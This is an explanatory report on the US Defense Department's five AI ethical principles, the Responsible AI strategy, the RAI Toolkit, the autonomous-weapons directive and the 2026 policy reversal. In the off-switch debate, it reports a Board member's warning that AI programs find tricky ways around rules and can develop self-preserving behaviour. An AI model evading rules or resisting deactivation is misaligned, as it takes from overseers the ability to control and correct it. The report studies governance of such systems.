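# The US Department of Defense's Responsible AI principles, strategy and implementation pathway

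## How the five principles were written and adopted

The AI Ethical Principles of the US Department of Defense (DoD) are five short statements on how the American military should develop and use artificial intelligence (AI). Under them, military AI must be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Secretary of Defense Mark Esper adopted the principles on 24 February 2020. They apply to all of DoD's AI, in combat and outside it, including programs that pick out targets in drone video and programs that sort personnel files. DoD later built a programme called Responsible AI on the principles, starting with a memo in 2021 and a detailed plan, the Pathway, in 2022. Since 2025, DoD has also been called the Department of War under an executive order.

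People still argue about the principles because they disagree about their effect. Some say ethical rules speed up AI adoption because commanders will use what they trust. Others say the "responsible AI" label restrains too little. Since January 2026, DoD's leadership has maintained that earlier restraints went too far.

### Project Maven and the request to the Board

In April 2017 Bob Work, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, set up a team to bring machine learning into the analysis of drone footage. Analysts faced millions of hours of video. Work wrote in the team's founding memo, the Department of Defense (DoD)'s *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017), that DoD needed to "move much faster" on AI. DoD explained that year that the team was starting with software to detect 38 classes of objects, especially for the fight against the Islamic State.

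Google was DoD's partner on the project, and in the spring of 2018 many of its employees protested. *Google Workers Urge C.E.O. to Pull Out of Pentagon A.I. Project* (Shane and Wakabayashi, 2018) reported that their letter had more than 3,100 signatures, including some from senior engineers, and that the software could improve the targeting of drone strikes. "Google should not be in the business of war," the employees wrote, in the text Global News printed. The company had already insisted that its technology was for "non-offensive uses only". *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) recounts that management held out at first, then let the contract lapse after several resignations.

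In July 2018 DoD asked the Defense Innovation Board (DIB), an independent advisory committee that does not speak for DoD, to propose ethical principles. The Board was then made up of technology executives and academics. Its chair, Eric Schmidt, had run Google, and another member, Milo Medin, was a serving Google vice president. The supporting document to the Board's *AI Principles* gives reasons that go well beyond one lost contract. The members wanted democratic rather than authoritarian states to set the norms for military AI, and they thought DoD's old ties with universities and industry had withered over thirty years. In 2020 Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, director of the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC), then DoD's lead AI office, told reporters that the outcome of Maven might have been different if DoD had had such principles when it launched the project and had been open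 about its aims.

### The rules already in force

Before 2020, the law of war already applied to any weapon with AI in it. This law consists of treaties, such as the 1949 Geneva Conventions, and customary international law, and its duties fall on people, not machines. For example, a commander must not launch a weapon that selects its own targets if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military gain. DoD also reviews new weapons, including those with AI, to make sure that they are not calculated to cause unnecessary suffering and are not inherently indiscriminate.

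DoD had one policy on autonomy, Directive 3000.09, which it issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. The 2012 text defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by a human operator. Designers must build such weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

The directive covers autonomous weapons, whether or not they use AI, and the Defense Innovation Board gave examples to show the difference between autonomy and AI. Pave Tiger and Seek Spinner, two radar-hunting drones that the Air Force cancelled in the 1980s, would count as autonomous weapons although they had no AI. The Navy's Sea Hunter, a crewless ship that tracks submarines, can carry AI but is unarmed, so it does not need the senior approval that the directive requires. The directive also does not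 cover software that ranks officers for promotion or predicts engine failures. The widest gap that the new principles had to fill was in such non-combat work, for which DoD had only its general values and no formal ethics framework.

### The fifteen-month study

The Board held three expert roundtables in 2019, at Harvard in January, Carnegie Mellon in March and Stanford in April. It held public listening sessions alongside the last two, but cancelled the one at Harvard because of a federal government shutdown. The guests included people with little sympathy for the project, such as Marta Kosmyna of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association and the sociologist Lucy Suchman. They also included AI researchers such as Yann LeCun of Facebook and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI. The Board noted that taking part did not mean endorsing the result. The philosopher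 Seth Lazar, who also participated, complained in his written submission, *Comments for the DIB Consultation on AI Policy Principles*, that most lists of AI principles mixed goals appropriate to any organisation with problems specific to AI.

The Defense Innovation Board drew on more than 100 experts and almost 200 pages of public comments, according to its main report, *AI Principles*. A DoD working group from about 25 organisations met monthly, with officials from partner countries. More than 20 generals, admirals and senior civilians "cross-examined" the draft, and the Board refined the parts they expected to cause operational problems. The Board also ran a classified red-team session, in which participants attack a proposal to find its weak points, and a tabletop exercise that applied the principles to realistic scenarios.

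The members began with 25 draft principles, Federal News Network reported in *Defense Innovation Board seeks 'off switch' to keep rogue AI in check*. By the public meeting of 31 October 2019 they had five, but they still disagreed about whether every system must have an off switch. Danny Hillis, a computer designer and entrepreneur, warned that AI programs find "very tricky ways around the rules" and can develop self-preserving behaviour. Medin thought the engineering was familiar, since a separate processor can supervise a system and block anything it must never do.

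The Board raised a practical objection to a strict rule in a footnote to its supporting document. DoD already uses weapons without AI that nobody can switch off or call back after a certain point, so a higher bar for AI could constrain DoD. The members settled on a requirement for "human or automated disengagement or deactivation" of systems that misbehave. The Defense Innovation Board's *Open Meeting Minutes* (2019) record that the deliberations "swirled around" the off switch and that the principles then passed unanimously.

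### The twelve recommendations

The Board issued the principles with twelve recommendations for putting them into practice. It wanted DoD to formalise the principles through official channels so that they would last, and it asked the JAIC to advise the Secretary on which policy documents would achieve this. It also proposed a steering committee, reporting to the Deputy Secretary, to ensure that AI projects were consistent with the principles. The committee's rank mattered because many offices make the decisions that shape an AI system, including those on data sharing, cloud computing and hiring.

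The most practically important recommendation was a risk taxonomy, in which the JAIC would sort DoD's uses of AI by their ethical, safety and legal risks. Mature technology in a low-risk role, such as a tool that schedules truck repairs, could then move ahead quickly, while an immature system or one whose failure could do serious damage would get more scrutiny. Without such a taxonomy, the five principles don't specify how much checking a system needs.

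In one of the other nine recommendations, the Board asked the JAIC to assess how well DoD was carrying out the principles. The Board also called for better testing methods, benchmarks that compare AI with human performance, and research into reproducible results, AI safety, and the effect of AI on deterrence and escalation. The rest concerned training for everyone from enlisted personnel to senior leaders, the growth of AI engineering as a discipline, and an annual conference on safety.

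### What each principle means

Each principle addresses a concern that participants in the consultation raised, as the Arms Control Association noted in *Pentagon Board Issues AI Guidelines*. The Defense Innovation Board explained all five at length.

"Responsible" means that a human being answers for what an AI system does. Before a system enters service, the people who set its requirements, buy it and test it are responsible. In combat, commanders and operators are responsible, and afterwards military justice and the liability of the United States as a state also apply. A commander can be responsible only with proper training and information about how the system behaves. Speed makes this hard, because if an American cyber system and an enemy one respond to each other faster than any officer can follow, nobody has time to de-escalate. For such cases the Board suggested equivalents of the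 circuit breakers that halt trading on a stock exchange, for instance a cap on the force a system may use or an extra layer of authorisation.

The principle of equity is mainly about people inside DoD. For example, if a service trains a model on past promotions to pick future leaders, and promotion boards unfairly favoured one group, the model will repeat the pattern and qualified officers will lose out. The Board deliberately avoided the word "fairness" because DoD does not seek fair fights. The Board also said a targeting system should be "appropriately biased" towards finding enemy combatants and sparing civilians.

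Traceability lets investigators reconstruct what happened when a system makes a mistake. If a drone's software mistakes a civilian truck for a military one, they need to know which images trained the software, who labelled them, and who was using it and for what purpose. The Board recommended datasheets that record where a dataset came from and what it is fit for, and logs of access and use. It also noted that small systems at the front have little room to store data, so more research would be needed to weigh the needs of after-action reviews against the limits on storage.

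CNAS (2019), a Washington think tank, summarized the reliability principle as a system doing what its makers programmed it to do, in the setting they programmed it for. The Board worried that AI makes mistakes no person would; one image classifier had mistaken a turtle for a rifle. Testing a model once, before delivery, is not enough if a unit keeps updating it with new battlefield data, because every update in effect creates a new model and errors can accumulate. The Board wanted the level of assurance to rise with the stakes, and accepted that a system that endangers neither people nor property might need little or none.

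A governable system is one that people can contain when it fails. A crewless ship that meets conditions outside its intended range should detect the mismatch and either call a human operator or stop. The Board conceded that humans cannot always be "in the loop" at large scale, and it did not demand constant supervision. But it wrote that DoD should not use a system whose full deployment could lead to unintended harm.

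### From the Board's text to DoD's

Esper approved the principles in a memo, which Military Times (2020) reported the next day. DoD kept all five of the Board's headings but changed the sentences under them. GovCIO Media's *Defense Department Officially Adopts AI Ethics Principles* called the list "just about identical" to the Board's. The adopted wording below comes from the Department of Defense's *DOD Adopts Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence*.

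| Principle | Board, October 2019 | DoD, February 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible | "Human beings" are responsible for "development, deployment, use, and outcomes" | "DoD personnel" are responsible for "development, deployment, and use"; they must exercise "care" as well as judgment |
| Equitable | "avoid unintended bias" that would "inadvertently cause harm to persons" | "minimize unintended bias" |
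| Traceable | "technical experts" understand the technology | "relevant personnel" understand it |
| Reliable | "well-defined domain of use"; tests of "safety, security, and robustness" | "well-defined uses"; tests of "safety, security, and effectiveness" |
| Governable | avoid "unintended harm or disruption"; "human or automated" shutdown; "unintended escalatory or other behavior" | avoid "unintended consequences"; "ability to disengage or deactivate"; "unintended behavior" |

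One change runs through the whole text. Where the Board wrote "should", DoD wrote "will", so that advice became a commitment.

The removal of "outcomes" is probably the most consequential edit. If an operator follows every procedure and the system still strikes the wrong building, the Board's text explicitly makes a human being responsible for that result. DoD's text covers the decision to use the system but leaves the result to other law, chiefly the law of war, which still binds the people involved. Changing "human beings" to "DoD personnel" makes it clearer who is bound, but excludes a contractor's engineers.

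The word "minimize" allows for some remaining bias, which is realistic for any system that learns from data. It also makes an office less accountable when a promotion model still disadvantages one group after reasonable efforts. However, DoD dropped the condition that the bias must cause harm to persons, so its version also covers cases such as a skewed forecast of demand for spare parts.

DoD broadened the traceability principle. The Board's wording required only that engineers understand a system, whereas DoD's "relevant personnel" can include the officer who relies on it, though DoD did not define who is relevant. It is harder to say whether DoD broadened or narrowed the reliability principle. The Board called for testing robustness, which means holding up under strange or hostile conditions, while DoD called for testing effectiveness, which means doing the job. A detector that finds tanks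 in clear test images is effective on those images, but camouflage may defeat it, and only the Board's wording named that kind of weakness as something to test for. The Board's phrase "domain of use" suggests terrain, weather and an enemy as well as a task. Both versions require testing over a system's entire life cycle.

In the governability principle, "unintended behavior" logically includes escalation, so the adopted text covers everything the Board's did. But it drops the explicit mention of escalation, which signaled to designers and testers that escalation deserves its own check. Neither version guarantees that a human can disengage or deactivate a system, because the Board's "or" already allowed an automatic mechanism instead. The Board's text could, however, be read as requiring designers to say which of the two a system had, while DoD's requires only that the ability exist.

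DoD gave one general explanation for these changes. According to Navy Times (2020), Shanahan said that lawyers had made most of them to suit the language to the department, and that the result kept "the spirit and intent" of the Board's proposal. He also defended "relevant personnel" as broader than the Board's phrase. DoD gave no specific reason for dropping "outcomes", using "minimize", or cutting parts of the shutdown clause.

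The officials who presented the principles told reporters that DoD would not field systems that failed to meet them, but that it had yet to settle "who is held responsible" between the writing of software and its use in the field. According to Nextgov's *DOD releases first AI ethics principles* (2020), companies would at first see only "non-obligatory language in contracts", with no enforcement. The JAIC would coordinate the work and the AI Executive Steering Group would issue the guidelines, though the officials declined to name the group's members.

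In the Department of Defense's *DOD Adopts 5 Principles of Artificial Intelligence Ethics*, Shanahan predicted that the nation which put AI principles into practice would lead in AI "for many years". But The Next Web's *Pentagon unveils toothless ethical principles for using AI in war* (2020) expected little from the principles and complained that they contained hardly any detail on how they would apply on the battlefield.

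## The department's case: responsible AI as a way to faster adoption

The five principles came with almost no instructions for applying them. Kathleen Hicks, Deputy Secretary of Defense from 2021 to 2025, set up the Responsible AI (RAI) programme to supply those instructions. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) led the programme from 2022, the year it absorbed the JAIC, and became the Super Intelligence Office in late 2026. Hicks and the CDAO both presented RAI as a way to get AI into service sooner.

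### The argument from trust

The department's argument starts from the risk that it will buy AI systems nobody uses. A soldier who can't tell when a program is wrong will either check all its output by hand, which saves no time, or leave it switched off. The 2022 Pathway states that its "desired end state for RAI is trust", in a passage quoted in FCW's *The Pentagon's plan for 'responsible AI'*. It argues that without trust, service members would not use AI effectively and the American public would not support it. Allies face a similar choice when they decide whether to share data with an American system or connect their own systems to it. Companies also choose whether to work with DoD, and Google had already let its Project Maven contract lapse.

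Smith (2022), in *DoD Responsible AI (RAI) Strategy and Implementation Pathway*, summarised the goal for operators as "justified confidence", which rules out both blind faith and suspicion. Testing shows DoD where a system works, and documentation lets people who did not build it check the results. A commander who knows that a detector works well in daylight but poorly in snow can use it at once in daylight. Without that knowledge, the commander may hesitate in both conditions, or use it in both and cause a disaster that makes other units wary of AI. On this view, the same work makes AI both safer and faster to adopt. Secretary of Defense Lloyd Austin said of technology and values that "we don't believe that we need to choose between them", which the CDAO repeated in *Department's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Strategy and Implementation Pathway Maps the Journey* (2022).

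Most of this is plausible, but the argument leaves out how much time assessment takes compared with how much it saves. Assessment takes time on every project but saves time only on some. Suppose ten projects each spend four weeks on it, and it spares one of them a six-month rebuild. DoD has then spent 40 weeks to save 26. In that case, assessment speeds adoption overall only if it also shortens later reviews or persuades units to adopt systems they would otherwise have ignored. The second effect is uncertain, because soldiers may come to trust a tool through practice or a colleague's recommendation and never see its test report. The CDAO's *RAI Toolkit Executive Summary* calls it a "common objection" that RAI impedes fighting units and answers that RAI brings them more capability, but it gives no figures for time spent or saved.

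### The 2021 memo

RAI's founding document is a three-page memo that Hicks signed on 26 May 2021 (Department of Defense, 2021). In it, she reaffirmed the five principles and dated them to Esper's memo of 21 February 2020, three days before DoD announced them. She also wrote that DoD would have to build the principles into its "operating structures and organizational culture" as well as its technology.

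The memo divides the work into six areas, which DoD calls tenets. Governance covers oversight and accountability across DoD and within each component, meaning a military service, combatant command or defense agency. Warfighter trust covers training and a framework for testing, with real-time monitoring, measures of an algorithm's confidence and user feedback. The product and acquisition lifecycle tenet covers how DoD manages risk as it develops and buys a system. Requirements validation means writing RAI into the official statement of what a new system must do, before anyone builds it. The last two tenets are the ecosystem, meaning cooperation with allies, universities and industry, and the workforce.

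Making requirements a separate tenet is sensible. A contractor builds what the requirements specify, so if they don't call for a detector to recognise unfamiliar terrain, the program manager has little basis to complain when it doesn't.

To coordinate this work, Hicks created the RAI Working Council under the director of the JAIC. Its members were colonels, Navy captains or civilians of similar rank, drawn from the services, Special Operations Command, the general counsel, the inspector general and the offices for testing, budgets, intelligence and privacy, among others. Components had 14 days to name them, and the JAIC then had 30 days to train them. The broad membership matched the Board's point that many offices shape an AI system. But the Board had proposed a steering committee to oversee projects, while the memo gave the Working Council drafting and coordination tasks and no power to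 stop a project.

The council had to deliver a report on acquisition within 120 days and a presentation on staff skills by 1 October 2021. The final version of its main product, the Pathway, was due within 150 days, by 23 October 2021. DoD released it eight months late, on 22 June 2022.

### What the Pathway requires

The 47-page Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway turns the six tenets into 64 tasks, or lines of effort, each with a responsible office, a goal and an estimated timeline. The CDAO sets policy and coordinates, and the components do much of the work. The components know their own fields better than a central office does, as the Navy does with ships, but the result depends on how much effort each one makes. At the CDAO, Diane Staheli led the work as RAI chief, and Jane Pinelis, the head of AI assurance, oversaw both RAI and testing.

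Line of effort 1.1.2 puts a named person in charge of RAI in each component. According to FCW, these leads had six months to report significant barriers to meeting the RAI requirements, such as missing hardware or software. Within a year they also had to report good examples, best practices, how systems had failed and how to reduce the risks. If the components reported honestly, the CDAO would learn where the rules slowed projects down, which is evidence needed to judge the argument from trust.

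Line of effort 1.1.6 calls for a channel through which users and developers can report concerns about how DoD applies the principles. An analyst who notices that a program keeps missing one kind of vehicle may have no standing in the office that bought the program, but could still report the problem through a separate channel. How well the channel works depends on who reads the reports and whether that person can act on them.

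Line of effort 2.1.1 requires DoD to develop a framework for testing and evaluating, throughout a system's life, whether it works as intended, safely and securely. Line of effort 3.1.1 calls for standard contract clauses that give DoD a remedy when it cannot use a vendor's product in line with the principles. These clauses could be one of the strongest tools in the plan because they attach a commercial cost to failure. In 2020, officials had promised only non-binding contract language. The CDAO's toolkit, published in late 2023, still listed standard contract language as a planned addition.

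Line of effort 1.4.1, the task that could have changed the most, is much weaker. It directs officials to study whether DoD needs a procedure for reviewing AI systems against the principles, and they could complete it by finding that DoD does not. Until someone creates such a procedure, no senior official has to check whether a program that ranks officers for promotion meets the principles.

The other tasks described here are firmer because each requires a person, channel, framework or text whose existence an outsider can check. But they bind offices, not individual systems, so an office can deliver a testing framework on time even if no project uses it.

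### The principles enter the weapons directive

Line of effort 1.4.2, the revision of Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons, did apply to individual systems. Hicks approved the revision on 25 January 2023, seven months after the Pathway came out. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) reproduces all five principles and requires the use of AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be consistent with them and with the Pathway. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets an operator has selected.

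The directive supports this by requiring most autonomous weapons to pass two senior reviews, one before formal development and one before fielding. In the first, two under secretaries and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must verify that "plans are in place" to ensure consistency with the principles. In the second, a similar group must verify that the deployment and use of the AI will be consistent with them. The reviewers also check the testing, the legal review, the operators' training and the procedures for switching functions off.

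The senior review has large exceptions. It does not apply to semi-autonomous weapons or to certain defensive systems that an operator supervises and that fire only at objects such as incoming missiles. The directive does not cover unarmed systems or cyber capabilities. In urgent cases, the Deputy Secretary can waive the review. A waiver does not lift the separate rule that AI in weapons must be consistent with the principles, but without a review no senior official has to verify that it is.

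The directive also instructs the CDAO and the under secretary for research to formulate "concrete, testable requirements" for implementing the principles. Three years after the department adopted the five one-sentence principles, reviewers had to judge consistency with them even though nobody had yet turned them into tests.

In *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, Garamone (2023) reported for DoD's own news service that the revision left the core of the directive unchanged. The experts who spoke to Breaking Defense (2023) largely agreed that it added no major new limits, and they thought a flowchart and a new working group had turned a vague process into one that officials could follow. This is probably the best support for Hicks's view among these documents. A contractor who doesn't know how to get a weapon approved may never propose it, so a clear rule can speed up adoption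 even when it adds a step. But the clarity came from the flowchart and the working group, which DoD could have introduced without the ethical principles.

### From worksheets to toolkits

Most AI projects never go through the weapons review, so DoD relied on guidance for them. The first guidelines came from the Defense Innovation Unit, a DoD office that buys commercial technology and is separate from the Defense Innovation Board. The unit began work on them in March 2020, a month after Esper adopted the principles, and tested methods on its own prototype projects. It released the guidelines on 15 November 2021, according to Vergun's *Defense Innovation Unit Publishes 'Responsible AI Guidelines'*.

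The Defense Innovation Unit's guidelines consist of worksheets for the planning, development and deployment phases. The questions include who might be harmed by a system and how, according to MeriTalk. Vendors, their military partners and program managers must all address them in the unit's projects, according to its *RAI Guidelines 2022 in Review*.

The CDAO built its RAI Toolkit on these worksheets and a risk framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, and released it to the public on 14 November 2023. Margie Palmieri, a deputy chief of the office, said DoD staff and international partners had received it a couple of months earlier, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon releases responsible AI toolkit* (2023).

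The toolkit is a website with a long questionnaire, called SHIELD after the initials of its six activities. A team first sets out the laws, policies and risks that apply to its project, then decides how to measure each of them. The team then works on the problems it finds, evaluates the results, records them and monitors the system in use. The questions follow a project's stages, from intake, ideation and assessment to later ones such as testing, integration and deployment, and use. Each question is labeled with the staff who should answer it, so engineers can skip the questions for lawyers.

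Throughout, teams keep a list of "statements of concern", each a sentence or two on a risk or an opportunity, with an estimate of its likelihood and impact. They also fill in data cards, which are much like the datasheets that the Board recommended, and model cards, which serve the same purpose for trained models. For technical problems, there is a list of more than 70 tools, most of them open-source. The CDAO does not endorse these tools, and they still need the usual software approval.

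Some questions are marked as gates, which a team should settle before it moves to the next stage. But each project sets its own thresholds for passing, and the CDAO's *Responsible AI Toolkit* states that it is voluntary and has no legal or policy authority of its own.

The office's most concrete argument about speed, which it also makes there, is that a project can reuse records made along the way in later legal, security and weapons reviews, and the team can quickly show outsiders who ask what it did about each risk. This saves time only for projects that face such reviews. For a small tool that nobody would have examined, the records are extra work, although a short version of the toolkit with only the gates reduces it.

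The CDAO's *Defense AI Guide on Risk*, which comes with the toolkit, gives a method for scoring risks. Assessors rate each risk's probability and consequence, then look up its score on a grid. A likely event with extreme consequences scores 12, but the score falls to 4 if safeguards make the event very unlikely. Assessors then total the scores within each of six categories: social, technological, operational, political, economic and sustainability. When there is a dependency between two systems, part of one system's risk carries over to the other. For example, if the first system's social risks total 7 and the strength of the dependency is 30%, the second system's social total rises by 2.1.

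The grid is too coarse for the gravest risks. "Very unlikely" covers everything up to about 20%, so a one-in-five chance of a catastrophe gets the same score as a one-in-a-million chance. The guide leaves the acceptable level of risk to the decision maker and is explicitly not a test for whether to proceed. If a system misses the threshold, the guide advises escalating the decision to field it.

On 11 December 2024 the CDAO added a toolkit for generative AI, which produces text or images. It has much the same structure, with 33 more tools and a preliminary guide that helps users decide whether they need generative AI at all. Radha Plumb, then head of the CDAO, again defended it on grounds of speed, saying in the CDAO's *GenAI Toolkit Operationalizes Guidelines & Guardrails Memo* (2024) that leaders and service members had to trust AI tools before DoD could use them faster, and that a toolkit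 would help to deploy them rapidly. In July 2026 the CDAO's *Responsible AI* page still directed readers to the Pathway and the toolkit.

### An invented example: a vehicle detector

The system and numbers in this example are invented, but the questions come from the toolkit. An Army unit wants software that marks military vehicles in drone images so that analysts can look first at the images with vehicles in them.

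At intake the team has to define a specific use, as the reliability principle requires. It chooses daylight images of dry, open country, taken from a certain range of heights. The detector is unarmed, so the weapons directive does not apply. But the CDAO's *SHIELD Ideation* asks what could go wrong if people use a system for something other than its original purpose. An obvious risk here is that another unit might connect the detector to an armed drone. If an operator still selected each target, the result would be a semi-autonomous weapon, bound by the principles but exempt from senior review. If the drone selected its own targets, it would generally need both senior reviews.

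To apply the principle of responsibility, the team decides what the software may do without human approval. The software may reorder the queue of images but never delete one, and an analyst must confirm every vehicle before it enters a report. The team also writes a statement of concern: "The detector may mark a civilian vehicle as military."

During assessment, the team must decide which kind of error is worse. It tries two settings on images of 1,000 vehicles, 100 of them military.

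| Setting | Military vehicles found | Civilian vehicles wrongly marked | Share of marks that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 95 of 100 | 60 of 900 | 61% |
| Strict | 80 of 100 | 10 of 900 | 89% |

The sensitive setting is better for sorting images, because a false alarm takes an analyst only a few seconds to dismiss, while a missed tank could lead to deaths. For anything close to choosing targets, the 60 false alarms on civilian vehicles would be alarming. The team therefore had to define the use before choosing a setting.

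The principle of equity applies even to a program that classifies trucks. The CDAO's *SHIELD Assessment* includes questions on whether the data underrepresent some groups and how errors fall on different populations. The team finds that 50 of the 900 civilian vehicles are water tankers, and that even the strict setting marks 8 of them as military, an error rate of 16%, compared with about 0.2% for all other civilian vehicles. The training images contained hardly any tankers, which villages in the area depend on. Smith pointed out that every dataset has some bias and that RAI aims to reduce the unintended or harmful kind. The team spends five weeks collecting and labelling new images.

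Because of the traceability principle, the data card now records the gap, the source of the new images and who labelled them. If the detector makes a mistake, investigators can check whether it was trained on the old data or the new.

In testing, the team examines the camera, the data and the model separately and then together, and tries the detector against camouflage and in bad weather. The governability principle requires the system to detect and avoid unintended consequences. For object detectors, the toolkit suggests software that estimates when the model's output may be unreliable, for instance because an image is unlike its training data. The CDAO acknowledged that this addresses only part of one clause of the principle. The team therefore also needs a way to return to an earlier version or shut the detector down, and someone with the authority to do so.

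Before deployment, the unit runs the software on the computers it will use in the field. The CDAO's *SHIELD Integration & Deployment* also includes questions about whether the training worked, where users can report concerns, what protects whistleblowers and how the unit will find the cause of a failure.

The last stage is monitoring. In December it snows, and the share of images that the detector flags as unfamiliar rises from 4% to 30%. The officer in charge switches it off for snow-covered areas and keeps it on elsewhere, which is the kind of confident partial use to expect if Hicks is right. Finding the tanker problem early probably saved time, since withdrawing a detector that analysts no longer trusted would have caused a longer delay than the five weeks of new images. The same checks would have delayed a detector that had no such flaw.

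## Two opposed objections: too little restraint and too much

In the invented example, the Army unit used its detector only to sort images. None of the five principles would have forbidden the unit from using it to choose targets for an armed drone. The team would have needed better tests, fuller records and probably two senior reviews, but the drone could still have entered service. Critics of military AI conclude that "responsible AI" restrains DoD too little. Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth thinks DoD's earlier rules restrained it too much, and in January 2026 he redefined the term.

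### Human judgment without a threshold

The most specific complaint is about the word "appropriate". Both the first principle and the weapons directive call for "appropriate levels" of judgment, and the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) noted that the directive's phrase has lacked a clear definition. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) recounts an explanation by Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service that the phrase does not require manual control. People must decide how, when, where and why to use a weapon, but the weapon can operate autonomously once deployed.

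That covers very different cases. One commander might send an armed drone over empty desert for ten minutes to look for tanks, while another might send the same drone over farms and villages for six hours. Both assess the surroundings and decide to launch, but the second knows much less about what the drone will encounter in the fifth hour. The directive sets no number of hours or square miles beyond which human judgment becomes inadequate.

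The usual defence is that no fixed threshold would suit every context. A ship under missile attack may have only seconds to respond, and could be sunk if a person had to approve each shot. The same rule would cause few problems when planners choose a target building days ahead.

This is a good argument against a single number, but not against minimum requirements. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee included some in its draft of the 2027 defense bill. Under the draft, human operators must be able to supervise a system, intervene and take manual control. The system must give them adequate monitoring data and keep records of how it selected targets. None of these requirements sets a specific time or distance. The text largely follows a bill by two Democratic senators, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and the committee's Republican majority accepted it.

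The standard is also narrow. It covers only autonomous weapons, and Just Security pointed out that other kinds of military AI can affect civilians too. A program that recommends targets to an officer may not count as a weapon, but an officer who approves its suggestions faster than anyone could check them exercises little judgment.

### What the principles leave permitted

The principles do not list any forbidden uses. The *AI Guardrails Act 1 Pager* (2026), from the office of Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, describes a bill that would ban three uses of AI in DoD, including the launch or detonation of nuclear weapons. Slotkin wants some decisions to stay with humans "regardless of the merits" of AI decision-making.

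Better engineering cannot meet this objection. Suppose an AI system judged missile warnings more accurately than any officer, kept full records and was easy to shut down. It could satisfy all five principles, and Slotkin would still forbid it to launch a nuclear weapon. In a statement in Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026), Representative Don Beyer similarly opposed letting any machine decide by itself to kill a person. The principles mostly govern how DoD builds and runs a system, and leave open whether anyone should use it to make such decisions.

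Defenders reply that other rules govern what AI may be used for. The law of war already forbids attacks on civilians, and the principles add duties to it, such as keeping track of training data. The Defense Innovation Board was open about its limited aim, writing that it meant "neither to gloss over contentious issues nor restrict the Department's capabilities". The Board described the principles' purpose fairly, but in doing so it conceded the critics' point. The principles were never meant to forbid more than existing law does, so they offer little help to anyone who thinks that law permits too much.

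Critics also worry that the word "responsible" can make a weapon acceptable without making it safer. This worry has some basis, since the Board wrote the principles partly to repair DoD's relations with technology companies. If engineers drop their objections because of a label that rules nothing out, the label helps DoD recruit them without protecting anyone. The privacy group EPIC made a similar charge in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), writing that the White House memorandum "pays lip service" to constitutional rights.

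The charge is most serious when no one is held responsible for the harm. If everyone followed procedure and a drone still destroyed a civilian truck, the military justice system may find no one at fault. DoD's version of the first principle, which leaves out the Board's word "outcomes", does not assign responsibility in such cases either.

The best reply is that records kept under the traceability principle could show, for example, that a contractor left trucks of that kind out of the training data. But DoD would have to keep those records and let someone independent use them. If DoD publicly gave up a useful system because it failed one of the principles, that would answer the critics better than any rewording of the principles.

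### Hegseth's redefinition

DoD issued three coordinated memoranda on AI, data and innovation on 9 January 2026, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a law firm's guide for contractors. The AI strategy (Department of War, 2026) orders DoD to become an "AI-first" fighting force. Its section on Responsible AI is headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism".

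In that section Hegseth rejected AI models with ideological "tuning" that interferes with truthful answers. The CDAO had 90 days, until 9 April, to set benchmarks for objectivity as a main criterion for buying models. He also wanted models free from usage policies that "may limit lawful military applications". Vendors use these policies to list what customers may not do with their products. The under secretary for acquisition had 180 days, until 8 July, to override them by putting "any lawful use" language into every DoD contract for AI services. The CDAO also had to bring all existing AI guidance into line with the memo.

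Three days later, in a speech quoted in a LexBlog post, Hegseth defined responsible AI more briefly as "objectively truthful AI capabilities employed securely and within the laws" that govern DoD.

The 2020 principles put duties on DoD's own staff, whereas the new definition mostly puts them on vendors. Suppose a company's terms forbid customers from using its chatbot to plan air strikes. The 2020 principles require DoD to test whether the chatbot is reliable enough for that use, while the new clause stops the company from forbidding it. DoD could insist on any lawful use and still refuse to use a model that fails its tests.

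Other parts of the strategy make such a refusal less likely. Hegseth listed test and evaluation among the possible "blockers" to rapid fielding, and wanted DoD to be able to deploy the latest models within 30 days of their public release. He wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment usually means how well an AI system does what people intend.

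The strategy also created a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly, is overseen by the under secretary for research and engineering, and can waive any requirement not set by statute. The five principles come from a Secretary's memo, and the weapons directive is DoD policy, so on a plain reading the board could waive much of what RAI requires. The strategy does not explain how this authority fits with the Deputy Secretary's existing power to waive the senior reviews of weapons.

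### The case for speed and elected control

Hegseth bases his argument for speed on competition. According to Annett and Giordano's *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* (2026), Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, has emphasised that DoD historically used too little AI. If an enemy updates its drone software every week while DoD spends six months certifying one version, American troops will face better weapons, and nobody will record their deaths as a result of the certification. American caution also does not make other countries cautious. President Trump wrote in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) that competitors use military AI with "little regard for appropriate human oversight".

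The democratic argument against vendors' restrictions is that a company can change its usage policy at any time and no voter has approved it. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the same memorandum describes a chain of command that runs from the American people through the elected President to the soldier. A unit that depends on a model in combat also has to know that the vendor won't switch it off over a political disagreement. This should persuade even people who want tighter limits, because Congress has a better claim than a company to set them.

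However, it works only if elected officials actually set limits. "Any lawful use" allows everything Congress has not yet forbidden, which may be a great deal for a new technology. DoD's own lawyers will often be the first to judge what is lawful, sometimes in secret. Slotkin's complaint about the principles therefore applies even more strongly to this clause, because it also prevents vendors from forbidding lawful uses.

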